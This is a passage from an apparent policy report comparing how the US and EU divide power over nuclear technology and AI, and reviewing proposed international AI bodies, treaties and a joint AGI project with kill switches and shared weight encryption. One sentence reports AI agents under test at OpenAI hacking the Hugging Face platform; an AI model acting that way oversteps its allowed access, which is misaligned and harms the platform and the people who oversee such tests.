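More recent work differs on how long states can resist an authoritarian centre. Bednar, quoted by the Ford School in January 2026, argues that federalism makes authoritarian rule harder to consolidate by multiplying the centres of power. Gardner (2026), in *Can Federalism Protect Subnational Liberal Democracy from Central Authoritarianism?*, is more pessimistic. He finds that state governments often resist, but that the central government tends to punish and suppress them. He expects the usual outcome, in federal and unitary countries alike, to be competitive authoritarianism, in which elections continue but the government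 tilts them in its favour. *Can federalism constrain authoritarianism?*, a summary of his article, puts more weight on states' ability to delay authoritarian rule if they have their own revenue and courts willing to protect them.

Both views can be right if the length of the crisis matters. A president who disputes one election has a few weeks to win over officials in several states, which was not enough time in 2020, but one with years in office can withhold money from hostile states and help allies win control of them.

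The powers that let states resist the federal government also let them mistreat their own residents. *What Can Latin America Tell Us about Subnational Democratic Erosion* (2025) argues that American federal institutions are more favourable to undemocratic state governments than those of Argentina, Brazil or Mexico.

### The EU's democratic deficit

In the EU, critics usually complain that the central institutions are undemocratic. Andrew Moravcsik rejected this criticism in *In Defence of the "Democratic Deficit"* (2002). He compared the EU with real national governments instead of an ideal democracy. Elected politicians approve its laws, and it has little money and no police. National democracies also give unelected experts and judges most of the kinds of work the EU does, such as setting interest rates and enforcing competition law. He thought voters ignore EU politics because national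 governments still control the subjects they care about most, including health care and pensions.

In reply, the philosopher Andreas Føllesdal and the political scientist Simon Hix accepted in *Why There Is a Democratic Deficit in the EU* (2006) that the EU had many checks, but argued that democracy also requires rivals who compete for office with different programmes. Voters can replace a national government, but European elections are mostly about national politics and give them no clear way to replace the EU's leaders. A kind dictator might also give people the policies they want, but they could not make him continue. Without an opposition, people seldom hear what the EU could do differently, so their lack of interest does not show that they are content.

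How much this matters depends on what the centre decides. Experts can reasonably set the safety standard for a heater, because nearly everyone wants heaters to be safe. The euro area's debt crisis created much clearer winners and losers. In July 2015, 61 per cent of Greek voters rejected the terms that creditors had set for further loans. Eight days later their government accepted terms at least as harsh, because the alternative was probably to leave the euro. The lenders included German and Slovak taxpayers, who had elected governments too. Neither a Greek vote nor any election that Europeans held together could settle the matter fairly for all of them.

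European parties have tried to create a contest for Commission president by naming candidates. In 2019 the national governments passed over all the candidates and chose Ursula von der Leyen instead.

### Kant and the fear of a world state

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred a league of free republics that would not have a state's power over its members. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) points out that he still regarded a world republic as the ultimate ideal.

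In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls followed Kant in expecting a world government to be either a global despotism or a fragile empire whose regions constantly fought for their freedom. Michael Walzer added that a single state could not accommodate the world's range of cultures and religions, some of which survive only by keeping a distance from others.

Victims of a world state would also have no other country to flee to. Thousands of Black Americans fled to Canada after the Fugitive Slave Act made the northern states unsafe for them.

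Cosmopolitans, who hold that every person matters equally regardless of nationality, reply that Rawls rejected only one kind of world government, a single regime with all the powers of a national one. Pogge's scheme would give a world authority final say on some subjects and states final say on others. An authority that dealt only with nuclear weapons would have no legal power to censor schools or imprison critics.

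But a single power is sometimes enough for a government to seize the rest. The world government that Einstein wanted would have had sole control of offensive weapons, so member states could not have resisted it if it exceeded its listed powers. The danger would be similar if a joint AGI project grew into a world government, as some people fear.

Keeping the present system also harms people. The philosopher James Bohman, quoted in the same encyclopedia, describes democracies without shared institutions as "a thousand tiny fortresses" in which citizens dominate outsiders. Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as not being subject to anyone's arbitrary power, agrees that strong states and companies can dominate weak countries. He thinks a world state is infeasible and would rather strengthen international agencies and help weaker states act together. Iris Marion Young went further, proposing global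 regulators for seven fields, including security, trade and the environment, and leaving most everyday government local.

Kant's fear is therefore a good argument against giving a world body general powers or a monopoly of force, but a much weaker one against a body that can make binding rules on a few subjects and depends on others to defend it.

### People whose governments do not speak for them

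Any global authority would have to deal with unelected governments. Rawls would accept "decent" societies as equals if they respected basic human rights and consulted their people, even if they were not democracies. He would restrain aggressive "outlaw states" and assist "burdened" societies that lack the means to govern themselves well. Cosmopolitans object that a person with no vote at home gains little from a rule that treats her country as an equal.

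Shutting out undemocratic governments would not help their people much either. Those people would have no representation, even though the authority's decisions could affect them, and their rulers would not be bound by its rules.

Giving these governments votes according to population would repeat the mistake of the three-fifths rule. After abolition, southern states benefited from counting all their Black residents towards seats in Congress, even while they kept most of them from voting. The Fourteenth Amendment provides for reducing a state's seats in proportion to the adult male citizens it prevents from voting, but Congress has never applied this remedy. A world body could similarly count only people who can vote in free elections. China would be very unlikely to join on those terms, so the founders might have to choose between using a fair formula and including every country.

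People without a fair vote can still reasonably ask for the same protection from harm as everyone else, a share of the benefits, published reasons for decisions, and a way to complain that does not go through their own government. Democracies also owe this to people they exclude, such as the roughly 3.2 million residents of Puerto Rico, most of them US citizens, who have no voting member of Congress.

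### Protecting people as well as governments

In the EU, direct effect has let people complain without going through their governments. The Belgian airline Sabena paid Gabrielle Defrenne, a flight attendant, less than men doing the same job. The European treaty promised equal pay, but Belgium had not fully implemented this promise. In 1976 the Court of Justice held that she could enforce it in a Belgian court.

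People also need a vote that neither level of government can take away. American states were able to protect the 2020 election because the president did not control the count, but their control over voting had earlier let them exclude millions of Black citizens. A union can get much of the same protection with less risk of exclusion if member states run elections under minimum central rules and any voter can enforce those rules in an independent court. The changes to section 2 of the Voting Rights Act show that how well such rules work depends on how judges interpret them.

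The centre's power to use force against a member state is the hardest to design. Eisenhower needed it in Little Rock, and Trump used it in California in 2025. A ban would have left the nine students in Little Rock facing a mob, while unlimited discretion would let a president send soldiers into any state that opposed him.

One possible safeguard is to require a judge's finding before the central government uses force. Eisenhower sent troops to Little Rock after a federal court had ordered Governor Faubus to stop obstructing the students. Washington needed a judge's certificate before he could call out the militia against the whiskey rebels, but Congress dropped that requirement in 1795.

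## How the two unions divide power over nuclear technology and AI

Nuclear power and AI resemble what an international body would have to govern more closely than trade or taxes do, because a serious failure in one member state could harm people in all the others. The United States and the EU each divide power over both technologies, and the four arrangements differ a great deal.

### American reactors

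In 1946 Congress made atomic energy a federal monopoly under a new Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the country's enriched uranium and plutonium. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run reactors under federal licences, but they could not own their fuel until Congress changed the law in 1964.

The states gained a share of the regulation in 1959. Under section 274 of the act, a governor can agree with the federal regulator that the state will license radioactive materials in hospitals, factories and laboratories, including uranium and plutonium in amounts too small to sustain a chain reaction. The regulator, since 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), first checks that the state's programme is adequate and compatible with its own. It then reviews the programme every few years and can take back the licensing. About 40 states now have agreements, and they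 issue nearly nine tenths of the country's licences for such materials. The NRC still regulates reactors, exports and the disposal of highly radioactive waste.

This is what Aranson called "contingent decentralization", because the central government can take back the powers it has handed over. The arrangement also roughly follows Oates's rule. A hospital that loses a radiation source endangers people nearby, so the state has good reason to prevent such losses, whereas a reactor accident can contaminate several states.

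American states cannot regulate reactor safety, but they can refuse new reactors on economic grounds. In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their most dangerous waste. Pacific Gas and Electric argued that the ban was safety regulation, which only the federal government could carry out. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the ban. It agreed that only the federal government can regulate radiation safety, but ruled that states can decide whether a plant is needed and affordable. The Court accepted California's explanation that a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to close early, at its customers' expense, and declined to look for other motives.

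The federal government still has no permanent disposal site for spent nuclear fuel, so California has approved no new nuclear plant since 1976. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the site in 1987 and overrode Nevada's veto in 2002, but the project lost its funding about a decade later.

Under the 1983 judgment, a state may restrict nuclear power for economic reasons but not for safety reasons. In 2013 a federal appeals court struck down Vermont laws that would have let the legislature close a reactor, because legislators had made clear they were worried about radiation. The laws might have survived if legislators had not voiced that concern.

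States can also stop a reactor by refusing to help plan for emergencies. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC required an evacuation plan for the area around each plant. New York State and Suffolk County refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island because they thought the area could not be evacuated in time. The NRC licensed the finished plant anyway in 1989, but by then its owner had agreed to sell it to the state for one dollar. The plant had cost about $6 billion and never went into commercial service.

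### Euratom's uranium and France's bomb

Six European countries founded the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, in 1958. It is legally separate from the EU but shares its institutions, and all 27 EU members belong.

Article 86 of the Euratom treaty makes the Community the owner of all enriched uranium and plutonium in civilian use in its member states, which on paper goes further than anything in American law today. In practice, this ownership is close to a legal fiction, because whoever holds the material has an unlimited right to use and consume it and bears any gain or loss in its value. When the UK left Euratom, the Community gave up its title to the material there, including the world's largest civilian stockpile of plutonium, which stayed in the UK.

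Euratom's Supply Agency has somewhat more influence. It has the exclusive right to conclude contracts for nuclear fuel, but power companies usually find a supplier, agree on a price and then send the contract to the agency, which can refuse to sign. In the 1990s it would not approve, as written, a German company's contract to buy cheap uranium from the former Soviet Union, because it wanted to limit Europe's dependence on that source. The EU courts upheld its decision.

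Euratom's inspectors have the most real power. They may enter any site with civilian nuclear material, read its records and question its staff. If an operator refuses, the Commission can ask the president of the Court of Justice for an order. The Commission can also punish the operator directly, as Hamilton argued a union should be able to do. In 1990 it put a German fuel manufacturer under outside administration for four months for breaking uranium accounting rules.

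The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects many of the same plants as Euratom to verify that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty do not divert nuclear material to weapons. When governments negotiated that treaty in the 1960s, the Soviet Union objected that Euratom's members would be inspecting themselves. A 1973 agreement allowed both bodies to inspect. Since 1992 they have shared equipment and divided up some of the work, but the IAEA must still reach its own conclusions. The overlap costs money, but a government that wanted to hide a diversion would have to deceive both bodies.

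Euratom does not own or inspect nuclear material for military use. Jean Monnet, the French official behind the coal and steel community, had wanted Euratom's members to give up nuclear weapons. France refused and tested its first bomb in February 1960, two years after the Euratom treaty took effect.

Member states also decide whether to use nuclear power. France gets about two thirds of its electricity from reactors, while Germany closed its last three in 2023. National regulators license the reactors. The EU had no binding law on reactor safety until 2009. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, it also required experts from different countries to review one another's safety work at least every six years.

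### The EU's AI Act

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, before most member states had AI laws of their own. The act rests mainly on Article 114, the internal-market power, but its limits on police use of biometric data rest on the EU's power over data protection. The Commission argued that different national rules would divide the market. Member states therefore mostly cannot add requirements for the systems the act covers, although they may protect workers more strictly and legislate on subjects the act does not cover. Italy made harmful deepfakes a crime in 2025.

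The act bans a few uses of AI and imposes strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as choosing whom to hire. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Lawmakers added these rules to the Commission's 2021 draft after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computational operations belongs in this group.

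The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most uses of AI. If a Dutch firm sells software that ranks job applicants using an American company's model, a Dutch authority supervises the software and the AI Office supervises the model. When the Dutch authority cannot get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to test a model, fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and order the model off the European market.

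The national part of this system has been slower. Many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, and the technical standards that companies needed were also late. In 2026 the EU amended the act to delay most high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices to August 2028.

The amendments also moved some supervision to the centre. If one company makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, the AI Office now generally supervises both. National authorities still supervise some fields, including policing, border control and banking. In the earlier example, the AI Office would supervise the job-ranking software instead of the Dutch authority if the American company had made the software itself.

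The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Member states kept control over these uses, as they did over military uses of nuclear technology under Euratom.

### American states and the executive order

The United States has no federal statute on the safety of advanced AI models, so the binding rules come from the states. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites a count of 107 AI laws that 41 states passed in 2024. Most were narrow, such as bans on using AI to create sexual images of children.

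California has since regulated the developers of the most capable models. Its law, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and large ones must also publish their plans for preventing catastrophes. New York has a similar law, and the Illinois legislature passed one that also requires independent audits. Both require incident reports within 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

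Opponents of such laws first asked Congress for a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation, with no federal rules to replace it, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal. President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

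An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needed a court, Congress or the states themselves to do it. Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies to guard against discrimination when AI helped decide who got a job, a loan or a home. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the law on 9 April 2026. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case, its first intervention against a state AI law, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported.

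The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado's act violated the Fourteenth Amendment because it required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. The department did not claim that federal law preempted the act.

No court has decided whether that is right. Colorado's attorney general agreed to delay enforcement, and on 14 May the state replaced the act before it had taken effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duties to assess and manage risks. From January 2027, companies must tell people when an automated system materially influences such a decision and explain an unfavourable result within 30 days. People can also request human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".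 EPIC, a privacy group, objects that many industries are exempt and that people cannot sue companies that break the law.

The court's order pausing enforcement also covers the new law, and it lasts until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request to block that law. Enforcement was still suspended in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

The lawsuit probably sped up Colorado's retreat, but it was not the only cause. Governor Jared Polis had criticised the original act as too complex on the day he signed it and soon set up a group to revise it.

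In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed its act. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

Minnesota has so far kept its ban on AI tools that turn photographs of clothed people into realistic nude images, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued in July on free-speech grounds, and the Justice Department backed the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September a federal judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). xAI has appealed.

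### Export controls on two models

The federal government can act quickly against an AI company even without an AI statute. On 12 June 2026 the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic, a leading AI developer, from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, because officials feared what it could do in cyberattacks. Bullock (2026) explains in *Congress Should Do Something* that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone. The order took the company's two most advanced models off the market until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

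Bullock objects that the government was caught by surprise, improvised with powers that were not designed for AI and may not have been lawful to use in this case, and gave the company no due process. He takes no position on whether the decision was wise. The lack of a federal AI law had left the federal government with a very strong power and few rules about when to use it.

### What Congress has proposed

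In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act. It would put much of the content of state laws on advanced models into federal law and require large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months. In return, for three years, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. They could still regulate what companies do with a model after its release.

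The sponsors' next bill, the FRONTIER Act, came in July. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers regarding transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reports. In November Trahan proposed a weaker version, "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does.

None of this is law. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). At the start of December 2026, state AI laws therefore remained in force unless a court had paused them or a state had changed them. Democrats were due to take control of the House in January.

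### The case for preemption

Supporters of preemption argue that AI models belong to a national market. Developing a model is expensive, mostly because of research and computing, but the finished model can serve customers in every state at little extra cost. Fu and Phillips-Robins oppose preempting all state AI laws, but they accept that, for this reason, the case for federal rules is strongest in model development. A developer cannot sensibly train one model for Ohio and another for Texas, so 50 sets of rules would add costs without adapting the product to local needs.

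A single state can also govern people who can't vote there. If California requires a change in how companies train their models, Texans will use the changed model too. Congress has overridden an outlier state before. In 2016, less than a month after Vermont's labelling rule for genetically modified food took effect, Congress replaced it with a weaker national one. Food companies feared other states would copy Vermont, and most experts thought the food was no riskier than other food.

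The third argument is that a federal agency could oversee AI auditors more competently than a state. Under the Illinois bill, AI companies would choose and pay their own auditors, who would need only follow "generally accepted" standards. Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by being lenient. Illinois gives no agency explicit power to write stricter rules, and he doubts that any state could run such a complex programme for companies based elsewhere. A federal agency could license auditors, ban conflicts of interest and withdraw the licences of auditors who approve everything. It would also have access to intelligence about weapons and cyberattacks that states lack.

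### The case against preemption

Opponents of preemption ask what would replace the state laws. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress has usually preempted state law only when it had a federal rule to put in its place, and the Supreme Court's sports-betting decision requires that a preemptive law regulate private conduct. The 2025 moratorium offered almost no federal rules in return. Even a good federal statute may go unenforced, and if states cannot act either, people lose Madison's "double security". Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would enforce the June draft, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

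States also work out rules that Congress later adopts. Bullock found that the June draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from California's law. California was the first state to limit car emissions, in the early 1960s, and manufacturers asked for national standards only when other states began to follow. If the ten-year moratorium had passed in 2025, Congress would have had much less state experience to draw on.

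Opponents also think that supporters exaggerate the conflict between state laws. A company that always reports within 72 hours meets both New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day one. Preemption could also remove more state law than it seems to. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody knows how courts would read it. A state law on children's use of chatbots might survive if it governed how companies offer the chatbots, but might not if it made companies train them differently.

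### Settlements between the two

Congress has often chosen a middle course between federal and state control. Since 1967 it has barred states from setting their own vehicle emission rules but allowed California to seek a waiver, so manufacturers face at most two standards. For nutrition labels, it wrote one national rule that states can enforce but not change.

Floor preemption would preserve state experiments but give up much of the uniformity that companies want. Someone would also have to decide which law is more protective. For example, a federal law might require audits and give developers 15 days to report an incident, while a state law requires no audits but allows only 72 hours. The state law is stricter on reporting but weaker on audits, so the answer depends on whether a judge compares whole laws or single clauses.

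Section 274 suggests a way to reduce these disputes. The NRC examines a state's programme before the state takes over, so companies know in advance whose rules apply. An AI regulator could review state laws in the same way, though an administration hostile to state regulation might reject them all.

### How quickly power moved, and with what results

| | Powers at the centre | Powers of the member states | Timing |
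|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear | Reactor safety, weapons | Whether plants are worth building, most materials licences | Federal monopoly in 1946, state share from 1959 |
| EU nuclear | Inspection of civilian material, fuel contracts | Weapons, reactor licences, choice of energy source | Treaty in 1958, first reactor safety law in 2009 |
| US AI | Export controls, voluntary testing | Binding rules on advanced models and most uses | State laws first, no federal safety statute yet |
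| EU AI | General-purpose models | Most other uses, military systems | Draft in 2021, law in 2024, full powers over models in 2026 |

Control went to whoever had the technology first. The US federal government built the first atomic bombs, so it could start with a monopoly and hand some powers to the states. Euratom had no such head start, and France would not give up its existing nuclear programme. Companies built advanced AI, so both unions depend on them for information about it. Wu argues in *Techno-Federalism* that in both the United States and China, the AI industry now acts as a regulator alongside central and local governments.

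The EU regulated AI before its members' laws had diverged much, whereas Congress usually waits until more and more states have conflicting laws. Acting early spared companies from 27 different sets of rules, but the EU had to add general-purpose models while the law was still being negotiated and postpone its high-risk rules before most of them applied. The American states produced several versions of a law on advanced models, which Congress can now compare, but residents of most states are not protected by such a law.

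Divided authority has left gaps in both unions. In 2017 the German city of Aachen handed out iodine tablets to residents who feared an accident at the Tihange nuclear plant, across the border in Belgium. Germany had asked Belgium to shut down one of its reactors, but neither Germany nor the EU could order the shutdown. For AI, the problem is more often a lack of staff and skills. Whittington, Thomas and Clinch (2026), in *Governing AI in Federal Systems*, report that European federations have had only limited guidance on carrying out the AI Act with the resources they have. Germany has set up a conference of federal and state digital ministers to coordinate AI policy, but its decisions are not binding.

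Central control has its own delays, such as the long failure to find a site for American nuclear waste. Critics also blame the NRC for slowing new reactors beyond what safety requires, though high construction costs and cheap natural gas discouraged building them too. With only one regulator, companies cannot apply elsewhere to avoid delays, and states cannot make up for careless regulation.

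## International bodies proposed for AI and the powers they would take

In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its government proposed that an international authority take over the dangerous parts of nuclear technology everywhere. Most bodies now proposed for AI would take much less power from states than that, but a few would take about as much.

### The atomic plans of 1946

A committee under Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, published the first plan in March 1946. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led its advisers, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The advisers rejected a treaty under which states would run their own nuclear plants, subject to inspection. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what its owners intended.

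The advisers instead proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium mines and run every plant able to make bomb material. It would leave safer work, such as research with medical isotopes, to national governments and firms. This would make inspection simpler, because any uranium enrichment by others would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries. A government that seized the plants on its own soil would still need many months to build bombs, and other countries would have plants too.

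Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN on 14 June 1946, added a requirement that violators be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The US would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with states first banning atomic bombs and destroying existing ones within three months. The Security Council veto would remain.

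On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan was useless without Soviet consent, and talks stopped in 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The plan failed partly because each side wanted the other to move first. The US would have kept its monopoly during the transition, while the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories to an authority in which America's allies had most of the votes. Acheson thought the quarrel over the veto was pointless, since punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rule. But in August 1945 Joseph Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, so he might well have refused more favourable terms too.

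### Advice and coordination under the UN

A scientific body takes no power from states. *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, finds that many are modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments without telling them what to do. The UN General Assembly created a similar panel for AI in 2025, along with a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first dialogue was a two-day meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society groups in Geneva in July 2026, according to UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026).

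Critics cited in the review doubt that the climate panel is a suitable model for AI. The panel could build on almost two decades of earlier international assessments, and its scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves, whereas companies hold much of the data on AI. Geoff Mulgan and colleagues proposed an observatory that would keep a global database of AI incidents and a register of the most important systems. The observatory would depend on reports from companies, which national laws would probably have to require.

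AI dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Most leaders there asked for more control over the technology, but few proposed giving the UN any power. On 21 September the scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after AI agents under test at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The same day 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. On 22 September Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, while President Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. The next day the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

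Guterres also urged governments to overhaul UN institutions that were struggling with existing problems, Slodkowski reported in *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026). A week earlier, his human rights chief, Volker Türk, had written that self-regulation by companies was "nowhere near sufficient", according to UN News' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026).

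Some campaigners for strict rules want national governments to act without waiting for an international body. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which wants to stop the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) called on every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and shut out firms that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Each government could do this alone, though a small country that shut out the leading companies would lose more than the companies would.

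### Certifying national regulators

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and check whether each country's regulator enforced them. The organization would certify countries rather than companies, so national regulators would still deal with the firms. Members would combine their market power by refusing to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

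Civil aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and audits national regulators. In 2021 the American aviation regulator found that its Mexican counterpart did not meet these standards, and stopped Mexican airlines from adding flights to the US. It restored Mexico's rating in 2023 after Mexico made the necessary changes.

The scheme resembles the American agreements on radioactive materials, but the federal regulator can take the work back from a state, while the AI organisation could only withdraw a certificate. Losing the certificate would be very costly for a small exporting country, but less so for the United States and China, because other countries depend on their products and chips. The proposal also leaves out military AI.

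### An inspectorate modelled on the nuclear agency

An inspectorate would inspect data centres itself instead of relying on national regulators. The usual model is the IAEA, the international nuclear inspectorate. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines it as one of five cases that might hold lessons for AI. The IAEA cannot punish a violator, but its governing board can refer one to the UN Security Council, where the permanent members have vetoes.

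Inspections work best when a dangerous activity looks different from a harmless one. An article in War on the Rocks gives the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. This is one reason the treaty banning biological weapons still has no standing inspectorate. Inspectors could find a cluster of thousands of advanced chips more easily than a fermenter, but they would then have to learn what the chips were computing.

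Two experts quoted by CyberScoop doubted that nuclear oversight is a good template for AI. Robichaud pointed out that the IAEA gives countries a reason to accept its inspectors by helping them build an expensive industry, and that they may not need such help with AI. Scharre warned that because an AI model is only software, a single leak could put it beyond anyone's control. Robichaud's objection is easier to answer, because members of an AI agency could offer one another access to advanced chips. To address Scharre's, inspectors would also have to check how well companies guard their models.

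The American law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that the United States and China should both want such checks, because mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each country. Whether they are right depends on how each government ranks the possible outcomes.

Suppose a government values joint restraint at 4, racing while the other side holds back at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back alone at 0. (These numbers are made up.) If it thinks the other side will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Restraint is better only if p is above two thirds. Inspections can raise p, so they could lead to a deal where there would otherwise be a race.

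If the government values winning the race at 5 instead of 3, racing is better whatever the other side does, and inspections alone will not change its mind. The argument therefore holds only if both governments believe that winning would be dangerous even for the winner.

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can limit how companies develop and release advanced AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, reached a compatible view the following week in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They suggest that verification could let the United States and China cooperate on a wider range of risks, because each would be more confident that the other was complying.

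### Treaties to limit or ban superintelligence

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty covering AI development that uses more than a set amount of computing power. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. States would have to obey the network, but it would consist of their own institutes.

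*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is much stricter. It accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with present methods would cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. Anyone who owns more than about 16 chips of the type used to train leading models in 2023 would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The drafters call their numbers guesses that need more study.

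The draft would also restrict research that makes AI more efficient, since a better method could produce a dangerous system with fewer chips. This would give an international body some authority over what scientists may study, which the IAEA does not have. Under the draft, a coalition including the United States and China would enforce the ban by controlling chips and, as a last resort, disrupting forbidden projects.

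Aaron Scher, who works on such a treaty, compared it with the agreements on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and on gases that damage the ozone layer. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, he warned listeners not to conclude that the idea was normal or certain to work. Manufacturers could replace the ozone-damaging gases with other chemicals, but *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

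A limit would also preserve the current ranking of countries in AI, a concern similar to the Soviet objection of 1946. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal to slow AI that would leave it permanently in second place. He wants the US to be ready to threaten trade restrictions, but only to obtain a deal that binds both countries.

### Building AGI together

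*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* also considers an international monopoly, in which one joint body develops the technology and everyone else stops. Like Lilienthal's advisers, it concludes that a monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than agreed limits, though states might lose some sovereignty. The paper finds it too soon to tell which approach is most feasible.

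In 2023 Jason Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a monopoly of this kind, the Multinational AGI Consortium. The most detailed version is William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", whose voting shares favour the United States. Five of its nine proposed founders already share intelligence with one another, and the other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential suppliers to the chip industry. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but MacAskill left it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. Companies worth more than $1 trillion could also buy a stake.

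Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations outside it. They would also have to let the project verify that the model was not learning to automate AI research. The project could change the threshold as methods improved. It would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI, and might pay for training runs three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, a drawback MacAskill accepts because a project far ahead of its rivals could stop for a few months at a dangerous moment without losing its lead.

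Half of the computing would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The data centres would be spread out to stop the host country from seizing them all, as with the atomic plants of 1946. The leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches. MacAskill does not say whether one leader could use them alone. If one could, New Zealand could shut down the most advanced AI in the world. If several leaders had to agree, the switches would be less useful against a sudden American takeover.

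If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt each model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and give each founder a part. Six of the nine founders would have to agree to decrypt the weights. The United States could therefore neither decrypt a model alone nor stop six other founders from doing so, though any four founders together could block decryption.

Countries outside the project could be "in good standing" if they kept to the training limit and did not attack members. In return, they would receive the equity reserved for them, access to some models, a fair share of newly valuable resources, and a promise from members not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all trade connected with AI. Members would decide who was in good standing by a two-thirds vote, and an accused country could not appeal to an independent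 court.

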